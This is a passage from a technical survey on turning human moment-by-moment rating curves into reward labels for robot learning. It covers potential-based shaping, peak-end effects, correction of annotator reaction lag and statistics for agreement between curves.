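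on top of the task's own reward. Over an episode of T steps the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs, leaving γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, an episode of finite length needs one more condition, a potential of zero for all terminal states. The sum is then −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does, so the extra rewards cannot favour one policy over another.

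This is stricter than counting changes in progress. Without discounting, the shaping in episode A adds 0.01 at each of the first 100 steps and subtracts 1 at the end. In episode B it adds 0.04 at each of the first 20 steps and subtracts 0.8 at the end, so the total is 0 in both episodes. The difference between success and failure has to come from the task's own reward, say 1 for a finished stack at the end of the episode. The shaping helps because the robot gets feedback from its first step instead of waiting 200 steps to find out whether it succeeded.

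| How the episode is scored | A (succeeds) | B (stalls at 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of heights | 150.5 | 152.4 |
| Sum of heights, γ = 0.99 | 50 | 62 |
| Sum of changes | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sum of changes, γ = 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Shaping, plus 1 for a finished stack | 1 | 0 |

The fourth row may be a surprise. If the learner discounts and the designer leaves γ out of the progress difference, the failure wins again. A little algebra explains this:

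Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is harmless shaping. The remaining term gives the agent a reward at every step equal to a small fraction of the curve's height, which is the original mistake on a smaller scale. In this example, the success scores higher only if γ is above about 0.994.

Recent systems with learned progress models differ on this point. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds the discounted difference to the task's reward and sets the potential of terminal states to zero, as the theorem requires. It also requires predicted progress to fall when the robot loses something it had achieved, since otherwise the shaping would reward the actions that caused the loss. *Grana* (2026) gives each short run of actions the discounted sum of plain progress changes, which approximates proper shaping more closely the nearer γ is to 1. *Grana* can also use progress without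 any return, by sorting steps by their change in progress and giving the better ones more weight when the robot imitates recorded behaviour.

*Tev* (2026), which trains AI agents on long tasks with an automatic check at the end, deliberately gives up the guarantee. Its reward is the plain change in progress, and progress reaches 1 only if the check passes. Any success therefore outscores any failure, and a near miss outscores an attempt that made no progress. This is useful when almost every attempt fails, because a pass-or-fail reward would then give the agent nothing to compare.

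Potential-based shaping is attractive for human curves because it tolerates error. It doesn't change which behaviour is best, even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. An annotator with an odd personal scale or a drifting standard might therefore slow the robot's learning, but would not change its goal. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built progress labels from moments that people had marked in videos as the boundaries between subtasks, and used the resulting model for shaping. After the model had seen one demonstration of a new task, a robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour.

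The guarantee has limits in practice. A model that sees only camera images doesn't know the full state, and *Rewarding DINO* (2026) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover this case. Its shaped rewards still helped. Most of the eight tasks could be learned only with a hand-written dense reward or the predicted shaping, though no method learned one of them, an assembly task. The theorem also doesn't cover live feedback that a program adds to the reward. Without discounting, potential differences cancel around any closed loop, but the feedback in the dog experiment added up to +1.20. Most importantly, shaping needs a separate and trustworthy measure of success. If people's judgement is the only measure, the curve also has to show whether the attempt succeeded.

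### Do moments predict the verdict?

Psychologists have compared moment-by-moment ratings with overall judgements since the 1990s, mostly for pain and pleasure. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had patients report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy or kidney stone treatment and later judge the total pain. The later judgements correlated with the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, but hardly with duration, although the colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 67 minutes. Psychologists call these findings the peak-end rule and duration neglect.

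Correlations like these could have other explanations, because a procedure with a terrible peak is usually bad on average too. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) therefore varied the ending. Students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, so it was worse by any sum of its moments. Yet about two-thirds of the students chose to repeat the longer one. *Duration neglect in retrospective evaluations of affective episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) found similar neglect of duration when people rated short and long versions of pleasant and unpleasant films.

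*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from this literature. Peak-end scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with overall judgements, and duration had almost no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the judgements about as well as the peak and the end did. The meta-analysis therefore supports duration neglect more clearly than the idea that people ignore everything except the peak and the end.

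*Patterns of Affective Reactions to Advertisements* (Baumgartner, Sujan and Padgett, 1997) found a similar pattern when people judged advertisements rather than their own pain. Viewers' feelings were recorded moment by moment, and their overall liking depended heavily on the emotional peak and the final moments. They also preferred advertisements whose curves rose.

Judging a political debate is more like judging a robot, because viewers evaluate somebody else's performance. Maier reports that viewers' live reactions to the second debate of the 2002 German election, whether recorded with dials or buttons, corresponded to their later verdict on who had won. Waldvogel, Wagschal and colleagues (2021), in *Validität und Reliabilität virtualisierter RTR-Messungen*, measured this relationship in three debates before German state elections in 2017. Between 173 and 269 people per debate watched at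 home and pressed one of four buttons on a phone or tablet, from very good (+2) to very bad (−2); no press counted as 0. The researchers averaged each viewer's ratings of a candidate over the whole debate and compared the average with the viewer's later judgement of that candidate's performance.

The live average strongly predicted the verdict for all six candidates. With party loyalty held constant, the standardised coefficients, which work much like correlations here, ranged from 0.79 to 0.89. Loyalty had almost no direct effect on the verdict, but it was moderately associated with the live ratings, with coefficients from 0.34 to 0.63. The Lower Saxony survey asked outright who had won, while the other two asked how well each candidate had performed.

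These figures are higher than the pooled ones for the peak-end rule, but they don't show that people add up moments. Everyone who watched a debate watched the same number of minutes, so a sum and an average rank the viewers identically, and duration can't affect the result. The analysis also didn't test whether the best moment or the closing statement would predict the verdict better. And a viewer who wants to be consistent may give a verdict that matches the buttons they remember pressing. The study does show that a person's moment-by-moment ratings and verdict can agree closely when both concern the same performance.

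### Reward models that drop the sum

Duration neglect usually does little harm to comparisons of robot clips, because researchers usually show annotators two clips of equal length, and the sum and the average always rank these the same way. The harm comes when the learner uses the fitted rewards to compare whole episodes of different lengths, because time spent in a fairly good state then counts for far more than any annotator intended. Sensitivity to peaks and endings can matter even when the clips are equally long. If the robot completes a stack and knocks it over in the last half-second, the average stays high, but most people would probably call the clip a failure.

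Even an annotator without any such bias may not be judging the sum of rewards. For example, nothing might get stacked in either of two one-second clips, but one ends with the green object firmly in the gripper and the other ends with the object on the floor, out of reach. Almost anyone would prefer the first clip. Yet both have a total reward of 0, so the usual Bradley-Terry model predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred.

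Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people compare clips by regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. They showed that, with unlimited comparisons generated by regret, a regret model can recover a reward function equivalent to the true one, whereas a model based on summed reward sometimes cannot. In their tests with a simple driving game, regret also predicted people's choices better than summed reward did and led to better policies.

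*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) analyses the related idea that people compare clips by cumulative advantage. This score is still a sum, but of a different quantity. Without discounting, and if actions have predictable results, each advantage equals r + V(s′) − V(s), so over a clip the advantages add up to

total reward + V(last state) − V(first state).

The formula has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the value function as the potential. It separates the two clips easily, since a held object has a much higher value than one on the floor. The advantage can sometimes also replace the reward in training without changing how policies rank. But the person's V depends on their beliefs about what will happen next. An annotator who wrongly thinks the grip is slipping will mark down a good clip, and if we assume their beliefs are correct, we will infer that they dislike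 such grips. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* therefore proposes a score called the bootstrapped return, which is the clip's total reward plus the person's estimate of the reward that will follow. This score makes it possible to recover the reward even when the person's beliefs are wrong.

A more radical option is to let the network learn how moments combine. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) computes a reward for each step from the history up to that point, gives each step a learned weight and compares clips by the weighted sum. A decisive slip can then count for more than a long uneventful stretch. Trained on comparisons made by people, the model solved control tasks where models that score each step separately and weight all steps equally failed. The drawback is that the reward for a step now depends on what came before, so the learning algorithm must keep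 track of that history as well.

Sketched curves are simpler to judge when a task has a clear goal, because the green band records the verdict directly and there is no need to add up the moments. Episode A enters the band, but episode B never does, no matter how quickly it reaches 0.8.

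## How late the curve is, and how delay is corrected

A curve drawn while a recording plays is always late, because the annotator has to perceive an event, decide what it means for the rating and move the device. In emotion research, this delay, called reaction lag, is usually between one and several seconds, which is long enough to attach many labels to the wrong behaviour.

### Perceiving, deciding and moving

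In *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, Mariooryad and Busso (2015) measured lags by hand in SEMAINE, a collection of videos in which people talk to an operator playing a happy, gloomy, angry or pragmatic character. Six annotators had traced the speakers' emotions with FEELTRACE. Mariooryad and Busso picked five moments when a speaker's expression clearly changed, and looked for the point where each annotator's curve responded. The average delay was 3.18 seconds for activation (from calm to active) and 3.45 seconds for valence (from negative to positive). Most delays were between one and six seconds, but for one event the valence delays ranged from 1.40 to 9.92 seconds. Sometimes an annotator didn't respond at all. In their review *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation*, Sethu, Mower Provost and colleagues (2019) also note that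 the lag can exceed three seconds.

Five events are too few to estimate the average lag precisely, but they show how much it varies. For activation, different annotators' delays in responding to the same event had a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds on average. The same annotator's delays varied more from event to event, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds. One annotator responded to one event after 1.84 seconds and to another after 6.36 seconds.

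A curve doesn't show how much of the lag came from perceiving, deciding or moving, but comparing different rating tasks gives some indication. In *THERADIA WoZ*, Fournier, Alisamir and colleagues (2024) had six students rate videos of older people doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant. The students rated five qualities with the same tool, one per viewing. Fournier and colleagues then measured the time from the peak of an expression to the peak of the curve.

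| Quality rated | Average delay (seconds) | Extracts measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 1.13 | 5 |
| Novelty (how unexpected events seem to the person) | 1.32 | 6 |
| Coping (how well the person can deal with them) | 1.33 | 7 |
| Arousal | 1.99 | 4 |
| Goal conduciveness (how far events match the person's wishes) | 3.30 | 5 |

The extra time for goal conduciveness probably went into deciding, since the same students used the same tool throughout. They had already watched each clip to rate novelty and pleasantness, which should have made them quicker if anything. Coping took only 1.33 seconds, although the psychological theory behind these qualities places it after goal conduciveness and predicts that more complex judgements take longer. The order of the shorter delays means little, because there were so few extracts and all were chosen for having a clear peak in their curves. The students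 agreed about goal conduciveness roughly as well as about any other quality, so a slow judgement isn't necessarily an inconsistent one.

Judging whether a robot is getting closer to its goal is much like judging goal conduciveness. The annotator's lag may therefore be nearer three seconds than one when the answer isn't obvious, although figures for emotion are unlikely to carry over exactly to robot videos.

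In *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance*, Vargas-Quiros, Cabrera-Quiros and colleagues (2022) had forty-eight online annotators watch clips of about seven seconds from a networking event and hold down a key whenever they thought a particular person was laughing. The same annotators also did a control task that required almost no judgment, in which they held down the key whenever a circle was on the screen. The share of annotators pressing the key rose and fell much more steeply for the circle than for laughter, so people differ little in how quickly they see a plain shape and press a key. Most of the spread in timing for laughter seems to come from judging when a laugh begins and ends. The ends were especially vague, perhaps because laughter often blends into speech. The study doesn't give an average delay for the circle, so the result shows only how much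 the annotators' timing varied.

Annotators also agreed better on when a laugh began if they could hear it. Some clips had only sound, some only video and some both. From silent video, annotators found 70% of the laughs in the reference labels, compared with 94% from sound alone, and the ones they missed were mostly faint. Models that detect laughter from video performed equally well whether their training labels came from silent video or from sound, perhaps because they could not learn from such faint laughs. But correcting for delay cannot restore a response that an annotator never gave, for example because a gripper lost its hold out of the camera's view.

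### What a lag does to the labels

At ten steps a second, a lag of two seconds puts every label 20 steps late. Suppose the gripper closes on the green object at 8 seconds, and the object slips out at 12. The curve rises at 10 seconds and falls at 14, so the first 20 steps of a firm grasp get a low label and the first 20 steps after the slip, when the gripper is empty, get a high one. Across many such episodes, similar images get contradictory labels, and a reward model trained on them will tend to predict something in between.

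How much damage this does depends on how fast the behaviour changes. Suppose its true quality rises and falls as a sine wave with a period of P seconds, and the annotator copies it perfectly but d seconds late. The recorded curve is then

sin(2π(t − d)/P) = cos(2πd/P) · sin(2πt/P) − sin(2πd/P) · cos(2πt/P).

Over whole cycles, the sine and cosine waves on the right are uncorrelated. Only the first term correlates with the truth, so the correlation between the curve and the truth is cos(2πd/P).

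| Lag | 60-second cycle | 20-second cycle | 8-second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 2 seconds | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| 3.3 seconds | 0.94 | 0.51 | −0.85 |

If an otherwise perfect annotator lags by two seconds, their curve has a correlation of 0.81 with the true quality of behaviour that varies over a 20-second cycle, and zero if the cycle is 8 seconds. With a 4-second cycle the correlation is −1, so the curve is highest when the behaviour is worst. The lag matters much less when progress is steady. If progress climbs evenly from 0 to 1 over 20 seconds, the curve is only 0.1 too low during the climb and still puts the frames in the right order.

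Annotation curves contain both slow and fast movements. In *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019) trained networks to predict emotion curves from speech and limited how fast the predictions could change. Cycles of eight seconds or longer were enough to predict arousal well. Valence also required faster movements, with cycles down to two seconds, which are the ones that a lag of two or three seconds disrupts.

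Delay affects brief events most. A robot's fumble can be as short as the average laugh in the networking clips, which lasted 1.14 seconds. A label of that length that starts one second late covers only the last 0.14 seconds of the event.

### One shift for the whole curve

The simplest correction moves the whole curve earlier by a fixed amount s, so that the rating recorded at time t + s becomes the label for time t. The remaining error is d − s. A common way to choose s is to try several values and keep the one that lets a model predict the ratings best. Khorram and colleagues tried shifts from 0 to 6 seconds. Performance improved up to 2.4 seconds for arousal and 2 seconds for valence, and for valence any shift between 2 and 3.2 seconds worked about equally well. They also report that Huang and colleagues had earlier found the best shifts to be 4 seconds for arousal and 2 seconds for valence.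 The best shift depends on the data and on the model used to find it, so a value taken from another study is only a starting point.

A shift also leaves the end of the recording without labels. If the video stops the moment the robot completes a stack, the annotator's reaction to the success is not recorded, and the final 20 frames have no labels. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the rating device on for a few seconds after the video ends.

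Measuring each annotator's lag is more direct. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues precisely marked the start and end of laughter in six calibration clips, then mixed the clips into every annotator's work. They compared each annotator's key presses with these marks and shifted all of that person's labels by the average delay. A robotics team could do the same with a few episodes in which an object falls at a known frame.

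Shifting the curve by the average delay doesn't correct for variation in the delay from one event to the next, even if the average is measured perfectly. In SEMAINE, the typical variation within one annotator was 1.7 seconds. If a stretch of the curve is still off by 1.7 seconds after the shift, its correlation with the true signal is 0.86 for a 20-second cycle and 0.23 for an 8-second one.

### Letting the recording choose the shift

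Mariooryad and Busso estimated the shift from the recording itself. Their method relies on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Here p(x, y) is how often the values x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. For continuous measurements, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose a speaker alternates between smiling for four seconds and not smiling for four, and an annotator rates the smiles high and the gaps low, but two seconds late. The recorded rating is then high for half of each smile and half of each gap. Knowing whether the speaker is smiling doesn't help predict the rating at the same moment, so the mutual information is 0. If we move the curve two seconds earlier, every smile coincides with a high rating and every gap with a low one, and the mutual information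 is 1 bit, its maximum here. The method tries a range of shifts and keeps the one with the highest mutual information.

Mariooryad and Busso applied this to measurements of facial muscle movements and head position, which software had extracted from the videos. An earlier method used correlation, which assumes that ratings change in proportion to the facial measurements. Mutual information can also detect other relationships, but it doesn't show whether ratings rise or fall with the measurements. In the smiling example, a shift of six seconds would also score 1 bit, since every smile would then coincide with a low rating. Real behaviour is seldom regular enough for this to happen, but repetitive robot movements might be.

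Emotion classifiers performed on average more than 7% better, in relative terms, with shifted curves than with unshifted ones. Mariooryad and Busso tested the classifiers trained on unshifted labels against unshifted labels, so the gain shows that the corrected labels were easier to predict, which is good but indirect evidence that they were better timed. Fixed shifts of one to three seconds also improved the results, and Vargas-Quiros and colleagues point out that a constant offset usually did as well as the mutual-information method.

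The method can also fail outright. Booth and Narayanan tried it on crowd workers' rating curves for violence in five Hollywood films, with ten workers rating each clip of about ten minutes. They allowed shifts of up to five seconds, which they considered generous, and the method found no shift within that limit. They suspect the cause was long stretches in which the workers saw no change in violence. This makes sense because a flat curve looks the same after any shift, so mutual information has no clear peak. Curves for robot tasks may have the same problem when the arm is idle for most of an episode or a single grasp is the only event.

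### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping allows the correction to vary along the curve. It matches each sample of one curve to one or more samples of another. The matching can stretch or compress time but cannot go backwards. Each match has a penalty, usually the difference in height between the two samples, and the algorithm finds the sequence of matches with the lowest total penalty. If an annotator was one second late at the start and three seconds late after getting tired, warping can correct both delays.

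Booth and Narayanan used warping on the film curves after the mutual-information method had failed, and limited the distortion to five seconds. Warping needs a reference curve, so for each clip they chose the curve of the annotator who agreed best with the others and aligned the rest of the selected curves to it. The aligned curves keep the reference annotator's lag. If everybody is three seconds late, the aligned curves match each other but are all still three seconds late. This lag hardly matters when rating the violence of a whole film, as Booth and Narayanan did, but it does matter when labelling the frames of a robot video.

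Warping can also match responses to different events. Suppose two people rate danger once a second in a seven-second clip. The first notices only a near-collision early on, and the second notices only a dropped object three seconds later:

First annotator: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0  
Second annotator: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0

The correlation between these curves is −0.17. Warping stretches the zeros until the two peaks line up, and the curves then agree perfectly. The algorithm cannot distinguish a late reaction to one event from a quick reaction to another using the curves alone, so agreement measured after warping is likely to be too high. This is a concern for the film study because Booth and Narayanan warped each pair of curves before measuring agreement and deciding which annotators to keep.

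A tighter limit on the distortion prevents some false matches but leaves long delays uncorrected. In SEMAINE, two annotators responded to the same event 8.5 seconds apart, a gap too long to correct under a five-second limit. Matching curves by height can also distort the timing of curves that were already aligned when annotators use the scale differently, for example when one never goes above 0.5 and another often reaches 0.9.

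### Networks that learn the delay

Khorram and colleagues built the delay into the network that predicts the curves, rather than correcting the curves first. One part of the network predicts emotion from speech, and another layer delays that prediction by τ seconds before it is compared with the human curve. The network learns τ along with its other parameters. The delay layer also smooths its output, partly because an abrupt shift would give the training algorithm no gradient for increasing or decreasing τ.

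Khorram and colleagues first trained networks that learned a single delay, using two collections of recordings. In RECOLA, French speakers solve a task together over a video link, and in SEWA, people discuss an advertisement by video chat. The delays started at random values between 0 and 20 seconds, and most ended between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, close to the best fixed shifts. Delays that started below zero tended to become positive, as they should if they reflect human reaction time. But the method isn't fully dependable, because the network can get stuck on a poor value. For arousal in RECOLA, 80% of training runs ended between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, but for valence only 45% did.

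The full version sorts the speech into overlapping groups by how it sounds and learns a separate delay and prediction for each group. Khorram and colleagues compared it with their earlier network, which could compensate for delay indirectly by taking in a long stretch of speech. They scored both by the concordance correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and, unlike ordinary correlation, also falls when the curves differ in average height or spread.

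| Recordings and rating | Earlier network | Network with learned delays |
|---|---|---|
| RECOLA, arousal | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| RECOLA, valence | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SEWA, arousal | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| SEWA, valence | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Every gain except the one for SEWA arousal was statistically significant. The new network also had far fewer parameters (37,000 instead of 703,000 for RECOLA valence). But on the SEWA test set, a rival system without explicit delays did slightly better, and averaging the two systems' predictions gave the best result.

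The network needed at least eight groups to predict arousal well and at least sixteen for valence, which suggests that one delay isn't enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each extra group also gives the network another way to predict emotion. A more specific test compared whole recordings with the parts that contain laughter. On whole recordings, performance improved as the maximum allowed delay rose to 7.5 seconds. On the parts with laughter, it dropped considerably once the network could use delays above 2.5 seconds for arousal or 1.5 seconds for valence. Annotators probably respond faster to laughter because it is easy to recognise.

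A network trained this way reproduces the annotators' delay because its output has to match late labels, whereas a reward model should score the present frame. With a single delay, this is easy to fix by removing the delay layer after training and using the prediction that feeds into it.

Alisamir, Ringeval and Portet (2022), in *Dynamic Time-Alignment of Dimensional Annotations of Emotion using Recurrent Neural Networks*, corrected the delay in the human curves moment by moment. One network rewrites each annotator's curve, and a second predicts the average of the rewritten curves at each instant from the sound at that instant alone. That input doesn't let the second network compensate for a delay, so the first has to remove it. To keep the first network from producing an unrelated curve, training also rewards similarity to the original, allowing for shifts of up to ten seconds.

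On RECOLA, the correlation between the combined arousal curve and a simple measure of the sound rose from 0.22 to 0.48. This is weak evidence of better timing, because the training directly rewarded a closer fit to the sound. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cronbach's alpha, is a somewhat better test. It rose from 0.48 to 0.53 for arousal in French speakers and from 0.38 to 0.47 for valence in German speakers, but for Hungarian speakers it fell from 0.11 to 0.05 for arousal and from 0.21 to 0.14 for valence. The Hungarian curves had agreed least to begin with, so the network probably had little common signal to align.

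Booth and Narayanan object more generally to building the reference curve from features of the recording. If the features don't capture what people are judging, the method produces labels that are easy for a machine to predict but no longer reflect human judgement. With robot data, one could align every curve to the closing of the gripper, which the robot records precisely. That would work well if annotators respond mainly to grasps, but if they respond to something else, such as the arm lining up with the object, it would move good labels to the wrong frames. Shifting the whole curve by a single amount limits this risk because it cannot change the curve's shape.

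### Crediting recent actions

When a live trainer clicks only occasionally, TAMER spreads each click over a window of recent actions. The original Deep TAMER, which uses neural networks to learn from images, assumes a delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds, with every value equally likely. A click at 10 seconds therefore applies to everything the agent did between 6.0 and 9.8 seconds. At ten steps a second, this is 38 actions, of which the trainer may have meant only one. Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with their own version of Deep TAMER.

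The method can still work because the wrongly credited actions vary. If the trainer praises every good turn, the turn falls within the window each time, while the other actions in the window change. After enough clicks, the turn should stand out. A ten-minute session may not provide enough clicks, and actions that regularly come just before or after the turn share the credit however many there are. Zhang and colleagues narrowed the window for their two maze games to between 0.2 and 1 second before the click. This spreads the credit over only eight actions, but if a trainer takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the window misses the intended action.

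For GUIDE's hovering feedback, Zhang and colleagues set the constant shift at 2 seconds in the bowling game and 1 second in the maze games. They chose these values by trying out the games themselves and used them for all 50 participants. Bowling may need a longer shift because a person has to watch the ball roll before judging the throw. If so, part of the delay is time spent waiting for evidence, and that part would vary with the game even for someone with instant reactions.

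One result suggests that the same shift doesn't suit everyone. People who did better on a reflex test, in which they clicked as soon as the screen turned green, tended to train better hide-and-seek agents. Zhang and colleagues think that faster responses matched the agent's actions more closely. GUIDE's agents did much better in the maze games than Deep TAMER's, but the systems differ in so many other ways that this doesn't show that a shift is better than a window.

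### Sketching on replay

Reward sketching avoids most reaction lag because the annotator can stop and go back, but the lag returns if the annotator draws the curve in one sweep. In a video with ten frames per second, an annotator who takes one second to react is 20 frames late when scrubbing at twice normal speed and five frames late at half speed. The timing should therefore be most accurate where annotators slow down or go back, which they are most likely to do at moments they consider important.

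The drawback is that the annotator may already know how the episode ends. Watching a recording twice at normal speed has the same drawback and doesn't remove the lag. The students in the THERADIA study could redo a curve after seeing it. By then they knew how the clip ended, but they still had to keep up with the video.

None of these studies compares how much replay improves an annotator's timing with how much hindsight changes the ratings. The laughter study comes closest, because its calibration clips compare live key presses with marks that a researcher made at leisure, but it treats those marks as correct and so measures only the lag. To separate the two effects, people could rate the same robot episodes in three ways: live, with free replay, and with restricted replay, in which they can go back but cannot see beyond the frame they are rating. The difference in timing between the live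 and restricted-replay curves would show the lag, and the difference in height between the two kinds of replay curve would show the effect of hindsight. If hindsight mattered, restricted replay would also be a practical way to collect labels, because annotators could take their time without seeing the ending.

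## Statistics for agreement between curves, and what each one misses

Researchers usually use a single statistic to summarise how well different people's curves for the same recording match, and the result depends heavily on which statistic they choose. In *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023), ten crowd workers traced the changing pitch of a tone. Cronbach's alpha for their curves was 0.97, close to its maximum of 1, while Krippendorff's alpha was −0.13, slightly worse than chance.

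### Shifts and stretches of the scale

Pearson's correlation measures how closely one curve follows a straight-line function of another:

r = s_xy / (s_x · s_y),

where s_xy is the covariance of the two curves and s_x and s_y are their standard deviations. Adding a constant to one curve, or multiplying it by a positive constant, leaves r unchanged. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, therefore treats correlations as measures of association rather than of agreement in the strict sense.

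The concordance correlation (CCC) penalises differences in average height and in spread:

CCC = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (m_x − m_y)²),

where m_x and m_y are the averages of the two curves.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in all the ratings that comes from real differences between the moments:

ICC = V_moments / (V_moments + V_annotators + V_error).

V_annotators is the variation between the annotators' average heights, and V_error is the remaining variation. This version measures absolute agreement. A second version measures consistency by leaving out V_annotators, so it ignores constant shifts between annotators. Dividing V_annotators and V_error by k gives either version for the average of k annotators instead of a single one. Cronbach's alpha equals the consistency ICC for the average of all the annotators.

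Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

For ratings on a numerical scale, D_o is the average squared difference between values that annotators gave to the same moment. D_e is the average squared difference between any two values in the collection, regardless of moment. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even when some skip parts of a recording.

Signed differential agreement (SDA), which Booth and Narayanan (2020) proposed in *Fifty Shades of Green*, uses only the direction of change. For curves with N samples,

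SDA = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ δ(t), summed over t = 2, …, N,

where δ(t) is 1 if both curves rise, both fall or both stay flat between samples t − 1 and t, and −1 otherwise.

A small example shows how differently these statistics treat a personal scale. Suppose an annotator rates five moments of a grasp 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A more generous colleague draws the same line 0.2 higher, from 0.2 to 1. A more cautious colleague uses only half the range and gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Each colleague's agreement with the original annotator is as follows:

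| Statistic | Generous colleague (shift) | Cautious colleague (narrower range) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Concordance correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ICC, one rater, absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ICC, one rater, consistency | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 1 | 0.89 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| SDA | 1 | 1 |

Whether a shift or a stretch matters depends on how the learner uses the labels. If each person annotates different episodes and the reward model has to reproduce the labels' absolute values, one annotator may give a successful grasp 0.8 and another 0.6. Pearson's correlation and SDA don't detect this conflict. If the reward is the change in progress, a constant shift cancels out and consistency is enough, but an annotator who uses a narrower range still produces smaller rewards.

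Most of these statistics also depend on how much the behaviour varies. If the arm hangs idle and two annotators keep their curves at 0.50, with unrelated wobbles of 0.01, their correlation is near zero even though they agree for practical purposes. Pooling episodes can instead inflate the correlation. If two annotators keep their curves near 0.9 throughout five successful episodes and near 0.1 throughout five failures, with unrelated wobbles that have a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation is 0.98 over all ten episodes but about zero within each one. The annotators agree only on which episodes succeeded, which a single success label per episode would also have recorded.

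### How alpha grows with the number of raters

If all the curves have the same variance and the average correlation between two of them is r, Cronbach's alpha for k raters is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula above follows from treating each curve as a signal shared by all annotators plus a part specific to its annotator. If each curve has a variance of 1, the shared signal has variance r and the individual part has variance 1 − r. Averaging k curves keeps the shared signal and reduces the variance of the individual part to (1 − r)/k. The shared signal's fraction of the average curve's variance is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which equals that formula.

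| Average correlation between two raters | 2 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Fifty people who barely agree with one another therefore get a higher alpha than two people who agree fairly well. Researchers often call an alpha above 0.7 acceptable, a rule that Booth and Narayanan describe as somewhat controversial. Twenty-one raters are enough to reach 0.7 even if their average correlation is 0.1.

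The value of 0.85 is correct for the average curve. If another 50 people from the same population rated the recording, the two groups' average curves should correlate at about 0.85, but two individual annotators' curves would still correlate at only 0.1. A project can therefore rely on the 0.85 if 50 people rate every episode, but if it assigns one person to each episode, the figure that applies to its labels is 0.1.

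In *Construction of a Chinese traditional instrumental music dataset* (2024), the ICC for how positive or negative a music excerpt sounded was 0.02 for a single rater and 0.86 for the average across raters. By the formula, a difference this large requires averaging a few hundred raters.

Even a reliable average curve may not match any individual's ratings. Upham and McAdams (2018), in *Activity Analysis and Coordination in Continuous Responses to Music*, examined 35 listeners' ratings of the emotion in a Liszt piano concerto. The average curve covered less than two-thirds of the range that a typical listener used. At one point some listeners' ratings rose while others' fell, and the average stayed flat in the middle, as it would have if everyone had found the passage neutral. A reward model trained on such an average would learn a near-neutral score for behaviour that some annotators liked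 and others disliked.

### Curves that share every rise and fall

To show what the usual statistics miss, Booth and Narayanan present two simulated curves that always rise and fall together but by different amounts. SDA is 1.0, its maximum, but Krippendorff's alpha is −0.50, Cronbach's alpha is −0.18, the ICC is −0.15 and Kendall's tau is −0.38. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of moments that both curves put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

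A pair of six-point curves shows how this can happen:

First annotator: 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8  
Second annotator: 0.8, 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.5

Both curves go up, down, up, down and up, so all five changes match and SDA is 1. But the first annotator's curve climbs over the episode because its rises are large and its falls small, while the second annotator's curve sinks because its rises are small and its falls large. Of the 15 pairs of moments, the annotators order 5 the same way and 10 in opposite ways, which gives a Kendall's tau of (5 − 10)/15 = −0.33. Pearson's correlation is −0.51 and Krippendorff's alpha is −0.46.

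Booth and Narayanan report that people judge their simulated curves to agree, which matches the SDA result. For reward labels, whether such curves should count as agreeing depends on why they diverge.

The second annotator's curve equals the first's plus 0.7, minus a further 0.2 at every step. If the second annotator saw the same behaviour but kept raising their standard, SDA correctly excludes the difference. But if they thought the robot was getting further from its goal, the two annotators disagree about the most important thing in the episode. We can't tell which is true from the curves alone.

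A high SDA with a low Kendall's tau is a sign of drift or real disagreement, since fixed differences in personal scale can't produce it. Two annotators who apply fixed, order-preserving scales to the same true signal would put every pair of moments in the same order, however far apart the moments are, so tau would be 1. The combination also makes it risky to train a reward model on comparisons between distant moments, since most of those comparisons would conflict.

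### Flat stretches and jitter

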